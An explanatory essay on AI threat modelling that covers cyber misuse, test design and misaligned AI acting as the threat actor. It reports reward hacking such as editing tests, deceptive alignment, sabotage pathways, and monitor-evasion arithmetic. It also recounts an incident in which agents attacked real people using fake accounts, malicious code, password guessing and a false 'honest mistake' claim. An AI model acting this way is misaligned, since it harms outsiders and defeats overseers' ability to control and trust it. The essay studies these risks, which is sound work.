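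How long customers are exposed to a software flaw depends on when defenders and attackers find it and how quickly customers install the repair. Suppose defenders would find a flaw after 180 days and attackers after 200, and customers take 60 days to install the repair. Customers are exposed from day 200 to day 240, or 40 days. If AI lets defenders find the flaw after ten days and attackers after 20, but installation still takes 60 days, customers are exposed from day 20 to day 70, or 50 days. Defenders still find the flaw first, but exposure increases because their lead has shrunk from 20 days to ten and installation has not sped up.

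Giving defenders the model first can help. If attackers get it 60 days later, they find the flaw on day 80, after customers have installed the repair. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests staged releases for this reason, but cautions that organisations are slow to install repairs and that many old systems can no longer receive them. A longer head start would not protect those old systems.

There is good evidence that cyber defenders benefit from AI. CSIS reports that AI systems in a competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 repairs. After a break-in, the AI company Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Anterola and colleagues report that the AI system TitanCA has found 203 confirmed new flaws in open-source software. These figures don't show whether attackers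 or defenders gain more, because attackers don't publish comparable results.

Defenders against biological attacks can use AI too, for example to detect outbreaks or design vaccines. But a vaccine needs trials, factories and people to give the injections, while a software company can send a repair to millions of machines overnight. An analyst can therefore reasonably subtract some defensive benefit from an estimate of harm from common cybercrime, but doing the same for a pandemic would assume that the defence arrives in time.

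The overlap between attack and defence also affects which safeguards are practical. The U.S. AI Safety Institute classifies help with spreading a chemical or biological agent as predominantly harmful, with very few legitimate uses, so a developer can refuse such requests with little effect on honest users. Cyber requests are harder to sort because a security team looking for flaws in its own software may make the same requests as a criminal. A filter strict enough to stop the criminal could also delay security repairs, and a cyber threat model should count that delay as part of the filter's effect on harm.

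## When the AI system is itself the threat actor

An AI system can also cause harm that nobody asked for. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, write threat models for this case but use the term differently. *Threat Model Literature Review* (Kenton, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) describes a threat model as two accounts, one of how people develop a very capable AI system and one of how that system then leads to catastrophe.

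When the AI system is the threat actor, a threat model has to explain why the system would cause harm. This isn't necessary for misuse, because an analyst studying ransomware doesn't have to explain why criminals want money. An AI system's tendencies come from its training and instructions, so analysts who expect different training methods may expect different harms from equally capable systems.

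Kenton and colleagues sorted published threat models by the technical cause of the problem and by the path to catastrophe. On some paths, a system seeks power because power helps with almost any goal. On others, people gradually lose influence as many systems interact, without any single system seeking to take it. This work came before ChatGPT's release and concerned future systems. Analysts can now compare the theory with real incidents.

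### Three proposed causes

A system may learn the wrong goal in training because the developer chose a bad reward, which is the score that training pushes the system to increase. Even when the reward is fine, the system may learn to pursue something else that coincided with it during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program still played skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

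A system may also learn to seek the reward itself. If a coding model gets a high reward whenever its program passes a set of tests, it may learn to make the tests pass by any means, including changing them. The developer usually can't distinguish this model from one that aims to write good code, because both pass the tests.

The most worrying proposed threat is that an AI system deliberately deceives its developer. Suppose a system has a goal its developer did not intend, and can work out that the developer would retrain it if the goal were discovered. Even if nobody trained it to deceive, it then has a reason to behave well until it can act without being stopped.

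The cause of an AI system's misbehaviour affects where an analyst should expect it. A system with a wrongly learned goal may misbehave openly whenever conditions differ from those in training. A system that seeks reward misbehaves where cheating would raise its score. A deceptive system misbehaves when it expects to get away with it, so its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that it is safe.

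### How the fields change

| Field | Human attacker | AI system as the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A person, group or state | A particular model, with its instructions and the software around it |
| Intent | What the attacker wants | Propensity: how often the system acts harmfully in a given setting |
| Resources | Skill, people, equipment, money and time | Ability, and affordances such as passwords, internet access and computing |
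| Pathway | From first attempt to harm | From an ordinary task to harm |
| Bottleneck | A step that stops most attempts | Often a step that needs a person's approval |
| Baseline | What the attacker could do without the model | No ordinary equivalent |
| Uplift | The improvement over the baseline | The whole risk, or the change when people give the system more access |
| Size of harm | The loss from each success | The same, but the loss may come much later |
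| Release condition | How outsiders get the model | Also covers use inside the company before any release |

Propensity is easier to measure than intent. A tester can count how often an agent deletes files it should have left alone without deciding whether it meant to. But the rate applies only to the setting the tester used. An agent that never deletes these files in a test without time or storage pressure may delete them when the disk is full and a deadline is close.

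The last row matters because developers use their models before anyone else does. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company used Claude Opus 4.6 internally for research, model training and security before releasing it. The developer's own systems may therefore be the first place where a model can do serious damage. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has built tests for this setting. In one, UK AISI gives a model AI safety research to do and checks whether it sabotages the work unprompted. In another, the model takes over a task in which sabotage has already begun.

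For misuse, the number of attempts depends on how many criminals there are. For an AI actor, it depends on how much work people give the system. If $N$ is the number of tasks in a year and $h$ the harm per success, expected harm is

$$H = N \times P(\text{opportunity}) \times P(\text{attempt} \mid \text{opportunity}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}) \times h$$

Affordances largely determine how likely an AI system is to get a chance to do serious damage, propensity how likely it is to try, and ability how likely it is to succeed. Suppose a company gives its agents a million tasks a year, and one in a thousand offers such a chance. If the agents try in one of every 500 of those tasks and succeed 5 percent of the time, the company can expect one successful attempt every ten years. Its next model is half as likely to try, but it succeeds 20 percent of the time, and the company gives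 it ten times as many tasks where it could do serious damage. The company can now expect two successful attempts a year.

A model can therefore be better behaved than earlier ones and still be more dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned release so far. It also found that the model was more capable than any before it, better at working around restrictions, and used more autonomously.

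These scenarios have no version without AI, as Murray and colleagues note, so analysts have to compare them with something else, such as the same model with fewer permissions or a human employee with the same access. In its February report, Anthropic considers both the risk its models add beyond that from other developers' models and the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own. With the second comparison, a developer can't excuse its own risk by pointing out that others are doing the same.

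### How frameworks describe the threat

Anthropic has published the most detailed of these threat models, starting with a pilot report by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025). In February 2026 it defined the threat, which it called sabotage, as a model using its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The definition covers models that pursue dangerous goals, whether persistently or only in some situations, and models that make an innocent mistake where the stakes are high.

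Anthropic lists eight pathways to harm. A model could do poor work across safety research or sabotage particular projects. It could plant hidden flaws in code or corrupt training data to help later models. It could copy itself to outside computers or keep running unnoticed inside the company. It could also sabotage research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

The harm in this threat model is indirect. Anthropic prioritizes versions that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by about half or more, for example from 2 percent to 3 percent. Nobody could observe such a change in a test, so Anthropic instead judges likelihood from how people use the model. It considers serious sabotage very unlikely if a model can't reliably do complex technical work and people closely review what it does. It considers sabotage highly plausible if models routinely do the work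 of senior technical staff with very little oversight, though the likelihood would then also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) renames the threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and argues in eight claims that the risk is low. It divides misalignment into three kinds: known misalignment, unknown severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour almost everywhere, and unknown severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. For each, Anthropic argues that the problem is unlikely, that the expected harm is low, or that its staff would probably catch it in time.

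Much of this depends on the first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving signs. If that is true, the absence of observed plotting is good evidence that there is none. Several later claims also depend on it and would weaken together if it were false, so an assessor shouldn't treat them as independent. Anthropic lists this among the limitations, along with the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

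One argument is that a misaligned model would probably try to cause harm more than once. If monitoring has an independent 20 percent chance of catching each attempt, it has an 89 percent chance of catching at least one in ten attempts. This is reassuring for harm that builds up slowly and that people can reverse, but much less so for a single irreversible act, which Anthropic covers in a separate claim, or for a model that can tell where the monitoring is weak.

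Google DeepMind's 2025 framework leaves out propensity. It sets two levels for "instrumental reasoning", the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal. A model reaches the first when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out the model undermining human control. It reaches the second when the company can't rule this out even with automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. This approach treats a model that could escape control as dangerous whatever its tendencies. The company doesn't have to establish a motive, but it may have to restrict models that would never have misbehaved.

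OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers most of this subject in its "Research Categories", which have no thresholds. These categories include a model acting for long periods without direction, underperforming in tests, surviving and copying itself independently, and undermining safeguards. The definitions of underperformance and undermining safeguards cover a model's propensity as well as its ability. The lack of thresholds has become harder to defend since OpenAI published this version in April 2025, because testers have now measured some of this behaviour.

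The EU's Code of Practice defines loss of control only by its result. It lists deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals as possible sources, and leaves developers to describe how these could lead to loss of control. This definition covers causes nobody has thought of yet, but it gives testers little guidance on where to start.

### The July 2026 test

The best-documented real case comes from a test by UK AISI, described in its *Incident Report*. The institute ran seven models 122 times on challenges in two simulated networks. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. On July 28, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, and stopped all the runs within an hour. In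 ten of the runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the most serious run. After trying the permitted methods and failing, Mythos 5 concluded that the target network got software from the code-sharing site GitHub, and picked a project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to press for approval. When an outside developer warned about the code, Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to add the code again. The maintainer never approved it, and the agent stopped only when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

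UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and it accepted part of the blame. The task was hard, and mistakes in some instructions ruled out the intended solution. The institute hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get access) and had no monitoring designed for the test. But agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

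Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and counted unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic considered the case about as serious as an earlier one, in which the same model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Anthropic also found that in six of the other eight runs with unsanctioned actions, the model repeatedly guessed at the password of the computer running the test.

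#### Did the model treat its target as real?

Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". If it had good reason to think they were fictional, the incident would reflect poor information more than a harmful tendency. UK AISI published an investigation of this question in October, summarised in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) and reported in full in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

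Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the run from just before the malicious submission. During long tasks, software periodically condenses an agent's history into a summary, and the agent continues from that. They edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was live. They then let the model continue while another AI system simulated the internet, so that nothing could cause harm. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would hurt a real person and whether the test's rules allowed it.

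With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

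Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was fictional. For example, it noticed a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers keep such files too. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found pointed towards a fictional maintainer, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to complete the task.

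Mythos 5 might instead have learned that people in security challenges are usually invented, which would also produce errors in one direction. But it kept attacking with 16 pieces of contrary evidence in its summary, and a simple habit of assuming fiction should have weakened by then, so the researchers' explanation fits better. Still, they rely heavily on what the models wrote about their own reasoning, which they acknowledge they have no clear way to verify.

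### Filling in the fields

| Field | July 2026 case | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Claude Mythos 5 as an agent, without cyber classifiers | Certain |
| Propensity | Unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs | Observed here, unknown elsewhere |
| Cause | Probably a drive to complete the task | Inferred from replays and written reasoning |
| Belief about the target | Often that the maintainer was fictional | Uncertain |
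| Affordances | Open internet, including ways to create accounts and contact people | Certain |
| Pathway | Fail at the task, choose a project, submit code, pressure the maintainer, use the code to reach the target | Observed up to the pressure, then hypothetical |
| Bottleneck | The maintainer's approval | Strong evidence from one run |
| Baseline | None | Other models in the same test are the nearest comparison |
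| Size of harm | None found | Harm from a successful attack unknown |
| Release condition | A government tester's research system | Certain |

Nine of 43 runs is 21 percent, but with so few runs the true rate in the same test could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent. That range assumes the runs were independent, which they weren't entirely, because one agent left messages on GitHub offering to work with others, and later agents found and used the accounts it had created.

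Other settings give very different rates, which a single figure for "the propensity of Mythos 5" would hide. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model has already failed at a security challenge and could attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code 60 percent of the time, GPT-6 Astra 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 8 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol 7 percent. The other four models did so 1 percent of the time or less. By contrast, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of its models' activity that found four incidents of comparable severity. Most of those records showed no sign of internet access, so the models may have had few chances to attack anyone.

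A model can also have a low attack rate for worrying reasons. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in the simulations, but its written reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles. Claude Opus 5 usually stopped because the attack was out of scope or harmful. An analyst who compared only the rates would rate GPT-5.5 slightly better, though it might attack more often without those obstacles.

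The case also fits the published threat models unevenly. None of Anthropic's eight pathways clearly describes an agent that attacks a stranger to finish an assignment. The EU Code's definition fits only loosely, since the institute could stop the agents as soon as it noticed them. The closest match is OpenAI's category for long-range autonomy, which includes undirected cyberattacks and social engineering. The omission from Anthropic's list weakens its claim that eight pathways are enough, which it made in August before reviewing the transcripts. The omission doesn't refute Anthropic's conclusion about risk, because the attempted harm was far below its threshold for catastrophe.

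### Evidence about motive

Behaviour in a single test rarely shows why a system acted as it did. An agent that breaks the rules to solve a challenge could be pursuing a high score, or it could have learned too strong a drive to finish tasks during training. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a way to separate such motives in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and observed whose wishes it followed.

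Later versions sided with the grader more often. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards, can strengthen a tendency to please whoever awards the score. It supports the second of the three causes and suggests that assessors should measure propensity again as training continues. But the run included no safety training, so the result doesn't show how strong the tendency is in a released model, and preferring a grader's wishes in an experiment is very different from attacking a stranger.

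The finding is consistent with what Mythos 5 did, since success was measured by solving the challenge. It can't establish the cause, because it comes from another company's model, which was trained differently. If the cause was reward-seeking, the danger would be greatest in tasks that are scored by an automatic checker and not reviewed by a person. If it was a general drive to finish the job, the same behaviour could also appear in ordinary work that isn't scored. A developer that doesn't know the cause has to test both kinds of task.

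### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a propensity test, which can bias the result in either direction. It may attack more freely than it would in real life if it concludes that its targets are simulated, or hold back if it concludes that someone is checking its conduct. UK AISI describes finding out whether models will misbehave as a much harder scientific problem than finding out what they can do.

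Both problems affect the July investigation. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of the simulated runs that the results it received were fabricated, so its attacks are weaker evidence about how it would treat real people. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, whereas Anthropic's newer models, which rarely or never attacked, raised the possibility much more often. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the newer models' restraint. UK AISI can't rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the test, and the present evidence doesn't settle the disagreement.

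Behavioural test results may become harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's published results for Claude Mythos 5.2. A review of the model's internal workings found that awareness of being tested had shaped one of its choices in 43 percent of its behavioural test records, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic reported little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse. Without that information, readers can't tell which way to correct the results.

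The objection applies less to real incidents, because the July attack reached a real person regardless of whether the model treated him as real. UK AISI also recommends counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. Some models write this in ordinary use too, so a model that misbehaves whenever it treats its situation as a simulation could do real harm by mistake.

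A developer can also put an upper limit on the risk without knowing an agent's motive, by assuming the agent will attempt harm at every opportunity. Suppose 50 tasks a year give the agent the chance to do serious damage, and it would succeed in 1 percent of attempts. The developer could then expect at most one success every two years. Allowing only five such tasks a year would lower the limit to one every 20 years. Google DeepMind's levels follow similar logic.

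This reply gets weaker as models improve. With a thousand such tasks and a 50 percent chance of success, the limit is 500 successes a year, which is too high to be useful, so the company has to depend on the model's good behaviour again. Tests of ability can also mislead, because a model might underperform on purpose. Opportunity is the easiest of the three to check, since engineers can inspect a network connection without relying on anything the model does. But even that can fail. In all four incidents Anthropic found in its records, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

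UK AISI now requires a specific reason before it gives an agent internet access in a test. Companies that use agents for everyday work will find that rule harder to copy, because the access that makes an attack possible is often what the agent needs to do its job.

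## How specific a threat model must be to guide a test

Company thresholds contain phrases much like "significantly help a low-skilled group attack a company", which two careful testers could turn into very different experiments. One might give students an afternoon to write scam emails with a chatbot. The other might leave an AI agent alone for a week in a copy of a bank's network. Both experiments would fit the phrase, but the same model could look dangerous in one and harmless in the other.

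The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies agree on what "significant" uplift means. That would help, but testers would still have to guess at most of the test's design.

### The minimum detail

A tester needs seven entries. If one is missing, somebody has to make it up, possibly after seeing the first results.

| Entry | What nobody can design without it |
|---|---|
| Actor's skill and time | Whom to recruit, and when to stop the clock |
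| Step tested | The task, and the defences around it |
| Tools allowed | The software, the computing budget, and whether the model's safeguards are on |
| Baseline arm | What the comparison group works with |
| Measure of success | How to score an attempt |
| Size of effect that matters | How many people or runs the test needs |
| Decision it would change | How often the test may give a wrong answer |

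A test's time limit alone can reverse its result. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy, the UK's hardest simulated network. It succeeded in every run that finished, but it would have succeeded in fewer than half if the testers had stopped each run after a day.

Naming the step keeps testers from choosing a convenient but irrelevant benchmark. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to consider mapping each threat model to particular tests, and gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well a model fixes bugs in ordinary software. That benchmark may indicate how much a model would help an attacker who has a lot of code to write, but hardly how much it would help one who can't get from one machine to the next.

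The list should include the decision because some mistakes do more harm than others. A developer that can withdraw a model next month might accept a test that misses a real effect one time in five. A developer about to publish open weights can't take them back, so it should use a more sensitive test.

CSIS published a comparable list in 2026. It pictures an attacker climbing a ladder towards a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for that attacker. Skill, money and equipment are rungs the attacker already has, and AI may add others. Its list has six items:

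1. the harmful outcome;
2. the actor, and what that actor already has;
3. the bottleneck that AI eases;
4. whether the attack becomes faster, larger, more reliable, better hidden or less dependent on expertise;
5. what people still have to do themselves, and which physical limits still apply;
6. whether the same ability also helps defenders.

Both lists cover the actor and the step. CSIS separately recommends comparing what actors can do with and without the model, which provides a baseline arm. But its list omits the time limit, the tools, the effect size and the decision, so an evaluator could complete it and still not know how many people to recruit. The minimum list leaves out the remaining constraints and the benefit to defenders because a tester can run a trial without them, though anyone who uses the result to judge risk needs both.

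CSIS's five possible changes also need narrowing before a trial. If testers measure all five, and each measure has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23 percent. Testers should choose the main measure in advance.

### Turning the phrase into a criterion

The company can be the invented furniture maker with 300 employees. Each row of this conversion adds one entry to the original phrase. Each participant works alone and plays the gang member who handles the network.

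| Entry added | Wording | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Actor's skill and time | People who can write simple programs, have never worked in security, and have five working days | What they have to do |
| Step tested | Get from one infected office computer to the backup server, in a network with up-to-date software and antivirus but no security staff | What they may use |
| Tools allowed | Free hacking software, and the model as an agent with its filters off and $500 of usage | What to compare the results with |
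| Baseline arm | Similar people with the same software and time, internet search, and the best free open-weight model | What counts as getting there |
| Measure of success | Copying a marked file from the backup server | How much improvement is "significant" |
| Size of effect | A rise of 30 percentage points, from an expected 40 percent | What the developer does about it |
| Decision | Release to the public, or only to vetted users | Nothing that affects the verdict |

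The developer tests with the filters off to learn what someone who got past them could do. A developer with a different question would turn them on and would need to write that down.

The developer will release the model to the public only if the trial rules out a rise of 30 points or more. This means the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the results, must lie entirely below 30.

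The figure of 30 points should come from the threat model. In the earlier example of extortion gangs, a gang that had broken in reached the backups 40 percent of the time, and the crime cost $200 million a year. If nothing else changed, raising that rate to 50 percent would add $50 million a year, and raising it to 70 percent would add $150 million. A developer that had set its limit at an added $150 million a year would choose 30 points, while one with a limit of $50 million would have to choose ten and would need a much larger trial.

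### Why the effect size comes first

Let $p_0$ be the success rate in the baseline arm, $p_1$ the rate with the model, and $\bar{p}$ their average. The number of people needed in each arm is roughly

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so a model with no effect produces a false alarm one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so the trial detects a real effect of the stated size four times in five.

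| Success without the model | Success with it | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | About 390 |
| 40% | 70% | About 42 |
| 40% | 80% | About 23 |
| 5% | 10% | About 435 |

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, an effect a third as large takes about nine times as many people to detect. The last two rows both describe a doubling, but it is much harder to detect when almost everybody fails. Testers who choose a very difficult step therefore need either a large trial or a way to score partial progress.

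Given these numbers, a developer may be tempted to choose an effect size that fits its budget. If it can afford 84 people, it might decide that 30 points is the effect that matters. But if a rise of ten points would be dangerous, a trial of that size would miss it about 85 percent of the time, and the developer could truthfully announce that it had found no significant uplift. This is harder to do unnoticed if the developer chooses the effect size before setting the budget, and publishes it.

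The opposite problem arises when testers run AI agents without human participants, because runs are cheap. With about 9,500 runs in each arm, they could detect a rise from 40 to 42 percent. In the extortion example, that rise would add $10 million a year, which may be too little to justify restricting the model even if the rise is statistically significant.

With 42 people in each arm, suppose 17 succeed without the model. By the usual approximation, the model passes if 20 or fewer succeed with it. Four extra successes are enough to fail it because, in a trial this small, an observed rise of ten points is compatible with a true rise of 31. With 390 people in each arm, the model could pass with an observed rise of up to about 23 points. This rule therefore gives a developer that believes its model is safe a reason to pay for a bigger trial. For open weights, a developer might want 95 percent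 power instead of 80, which takes about 69 people in each arm.

Anterola and colleagues give an almost equally exact criterion for an agent that works alone. They would require stronger safeguards once a model's rate of completing a 32-step simulated attack is distinguishable from zero. Each attempt gets 100 million tokens (small chunks of text a model processes), the supporting software stays the same, and the testers register the number of attempts in advance. The test has no baseline arm because no person takes part.

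Their rule takes effect when the lower end of the confidence interval is above zero. With the type of interval they use, one success is always enough to trigger it, so its strictness depends on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and a 92 percent chance in 50. Registering the number of attempts in advance, as they propose, prevents a developer from ending the test early while no attempt has succeeded.

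### What the Zero Energy result can inform

The UK's AI Security Institute has also had to fit its tests to its threat models. It moved from public hacking puzzles to simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, partly because the puzzles were too simple and represented defensive monitoring poorly (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*).

According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy tests whether a model can find and exploit its own route through a company network whose security design has been reviewed by experts. The models started on a computer that could reach the network, but they had no passwords for it. AISI told them to take control of the research division's Windows machines and gave them no further guidance.

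Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 percent, so chance is not a serious concern, but the conditions of the test limit its use.

| Threat model | What the result adds | Reason |
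|---|---|---|
| An agent without safeguards attacks a small company network that nobody is watching | A great deal | This is close to what the institute tested |
| The agent first has to break in from outside | Little | A router error let the models bypass the outer machines |
| The company's security team responds to alarms | Little | The range had automatic protection but no people or AI responding |
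| The company relies on cloud services | Little | The whole network ran on the company's own machines |
| A member of the public uses the released model | Little | The institute had switched the safeguards off |
| A low-skilled group uses the model as an assistant | Some, indirectly | No people took part |
| A ransomware gang's damage over a year | One factor | The result doesn't cover the number of attacks or the loss from each |

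The indirect evidence about low-skilled groups is stronger than it may seem, because a model that works alone makes up for its user's lack of skill. A trial with beginners would therefore add less for a network where the model can work alone than for one where it keeps getting stuck. The group would still need a copy of the model without working safeguards and a way into the network from outside.

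Safeguards need their own test. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had the same independent chance of succeeding, someone who tried ten times would get at least one answer from Astra about 59 percent of the time. But breaking into a network takes a long series of actions, and OpenAI monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky. Neither the refusal rate nor the Zero Energy result measures how often a customer could complete an attack.

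A test of the same model against different targets produced less dramatic results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 39 percent on the hard challenges, and it solved none in the top category, "Elite". Both tests involve difficult targets, so someone whose threat model specifies only "hardened systems" could cite either one.

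OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk, and the institute thinks its results support that rating. A model can meet the threshold through either of two capabilities. The results fit one of them well, which is carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. They provide much less evidence of the other, which is developing working exploits for unknown flaws in many critical real-world systems. The institute's view is therefore reasonable if Zero Energy counts as a hardened target. It may not, because the institute had turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked recent updates.

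### From a test score to a risk

Even a well-designed test measures only part of a risk. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that researchers often treat success on a cyber benchmark as direct evidence of danger. An assessor also has to judge how often attackers would use the model's abilities and how much harm they would do with them. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more victims at once, requires little expertise or helps them avoid detection. The harm depends on who adopts the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it brings in new attackers.

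Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Although language models could write fluent scam emails by late 2022, the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group's count dropped suddenly that year, which the group attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. This suggests scammers were limited more by web addresses than by writing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that slow adoption could also explain the figures.

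The researcher Cormac Herley argued that scammers make their emails easy to spot on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincing a model's emails are uses the wrong measure of success.

For their own test, Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot, worded to hide any bad intent. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered at least 90 percent of the questions, and answered between 33 and 55 percent correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still rated the risk as only moderate, because the answers would help attackers do familiar things somewhat faster but would not let a complete beginner carry out an attack.

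The distinction between ability and risk is sound, but the rating is less well supported. None of the 100 questions covered getting into a network or moving between machines, which are often bottlenecks. The study had no comparison group, although the paper recommends baselines. The rating is a judgment made without numbers, so another assessor could weigh the same factors and call the risk high. The rating also applies to the chatbots of 2024, and agents have since removed much of the need for expertise.

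Lukošiūtė and Swanda also recommend measuring costs. In the Zero Energy figures, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, which would pay for about 40 minutes of an expert's time at the $500,000 salary that Google DeepMind's researchers used to price attackers' labour. An attacker would have other expenses, but the cost of skilled work would no longer be a reason to avoid attacking a small company.

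Critics might reply that nobody can predict which abilities will become dangerous, so researchers should test widely and treat the results as early warnings. Lukošiūtė and Swanda agree that any risk framework will miss things, but argue that researchers with limited time still have to choose what to test. Events in 2026 give the critics some support. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said it had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". A tester who had waited for signs that criminals wanted such an ability would have had no test ready. Broad, cheap tests are better for noticing a change, and the seven entries matter most once a developer has to decide how to respond.

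### Too narrow

A criterion can also be so specific that a dangerous model passes. The criterion for the furniture maker begins with an infected office computer, but gangs might also reach the backups by tricking the outside firm that maintains them. If the office route works 40 percent of the time and the other route 10 percent, and the two are independent, a gang that tries both succeeds 46 percent of the time. A model that raised the second route to 50 percent and left the office route unchanged would bring the total to 70 percent, but the trial, which starts from the office computer, would find no effect.

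Testers can reduce this problem by fixing the outcome, the time and the defences while leaving the method open. Zero Energy worked this way, and the models exploited a router error that the institute had left by accident. In a range with one planted route, the testers might have learned only whether a model could find that route. But Zero Energy took five months to build, and when a model fails an open test, it can be hard to tell which step stopped it. Tests of single steps take less work to build and are easier to interpret. The Frontier Model Forum recommends basing decisions about thresholds on several kinds of evidence, though it says the right combination is still unclear.

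People also tend to generalize too far from narrow results. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that success at one task may be poor evidence of success at another, even when the two look related. An inexpensive benchmark may suggest a danger that a more realistic test does not confirm. A developer that passes the furniture maker's criterion has learned something about beginners and office networks, but would need another trial to draw the same conclusion about experts.

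### Too dangerous to publish

For a biological weapon, the step being tested, the tools and the measure of success may have to stay private for the same reason a full attack pathway would. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that a realistic test may also be too dangerous or unethical to run. CSIS argues that testers should not try to reproduce real conditions perfectly, given recent cases of AI models escaping from their test environments.

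The other entries can be public. A developer could announce that it gave science graduates eight weeks, compared them with a group using only the internet, and would restrict the model if it could not rule out a rise of 30 points. Outsiders could check whether the trial was large enough and whether the developer kept its promise. The developer could also give the full plan to a government institute before the trial, so that the institute can independently confirm that the task and scoring did not change afterwards.

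Cyber tests contain fewer secrets of this kind, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda released their questions because companies had already documented similar uses. But the Frontier Model Forum notes that published tasks and solutions can end up in models' training data, which inflates their scores. A developer therefore has a reason to publish the criterion but keep the task private, even when the task is harmless.
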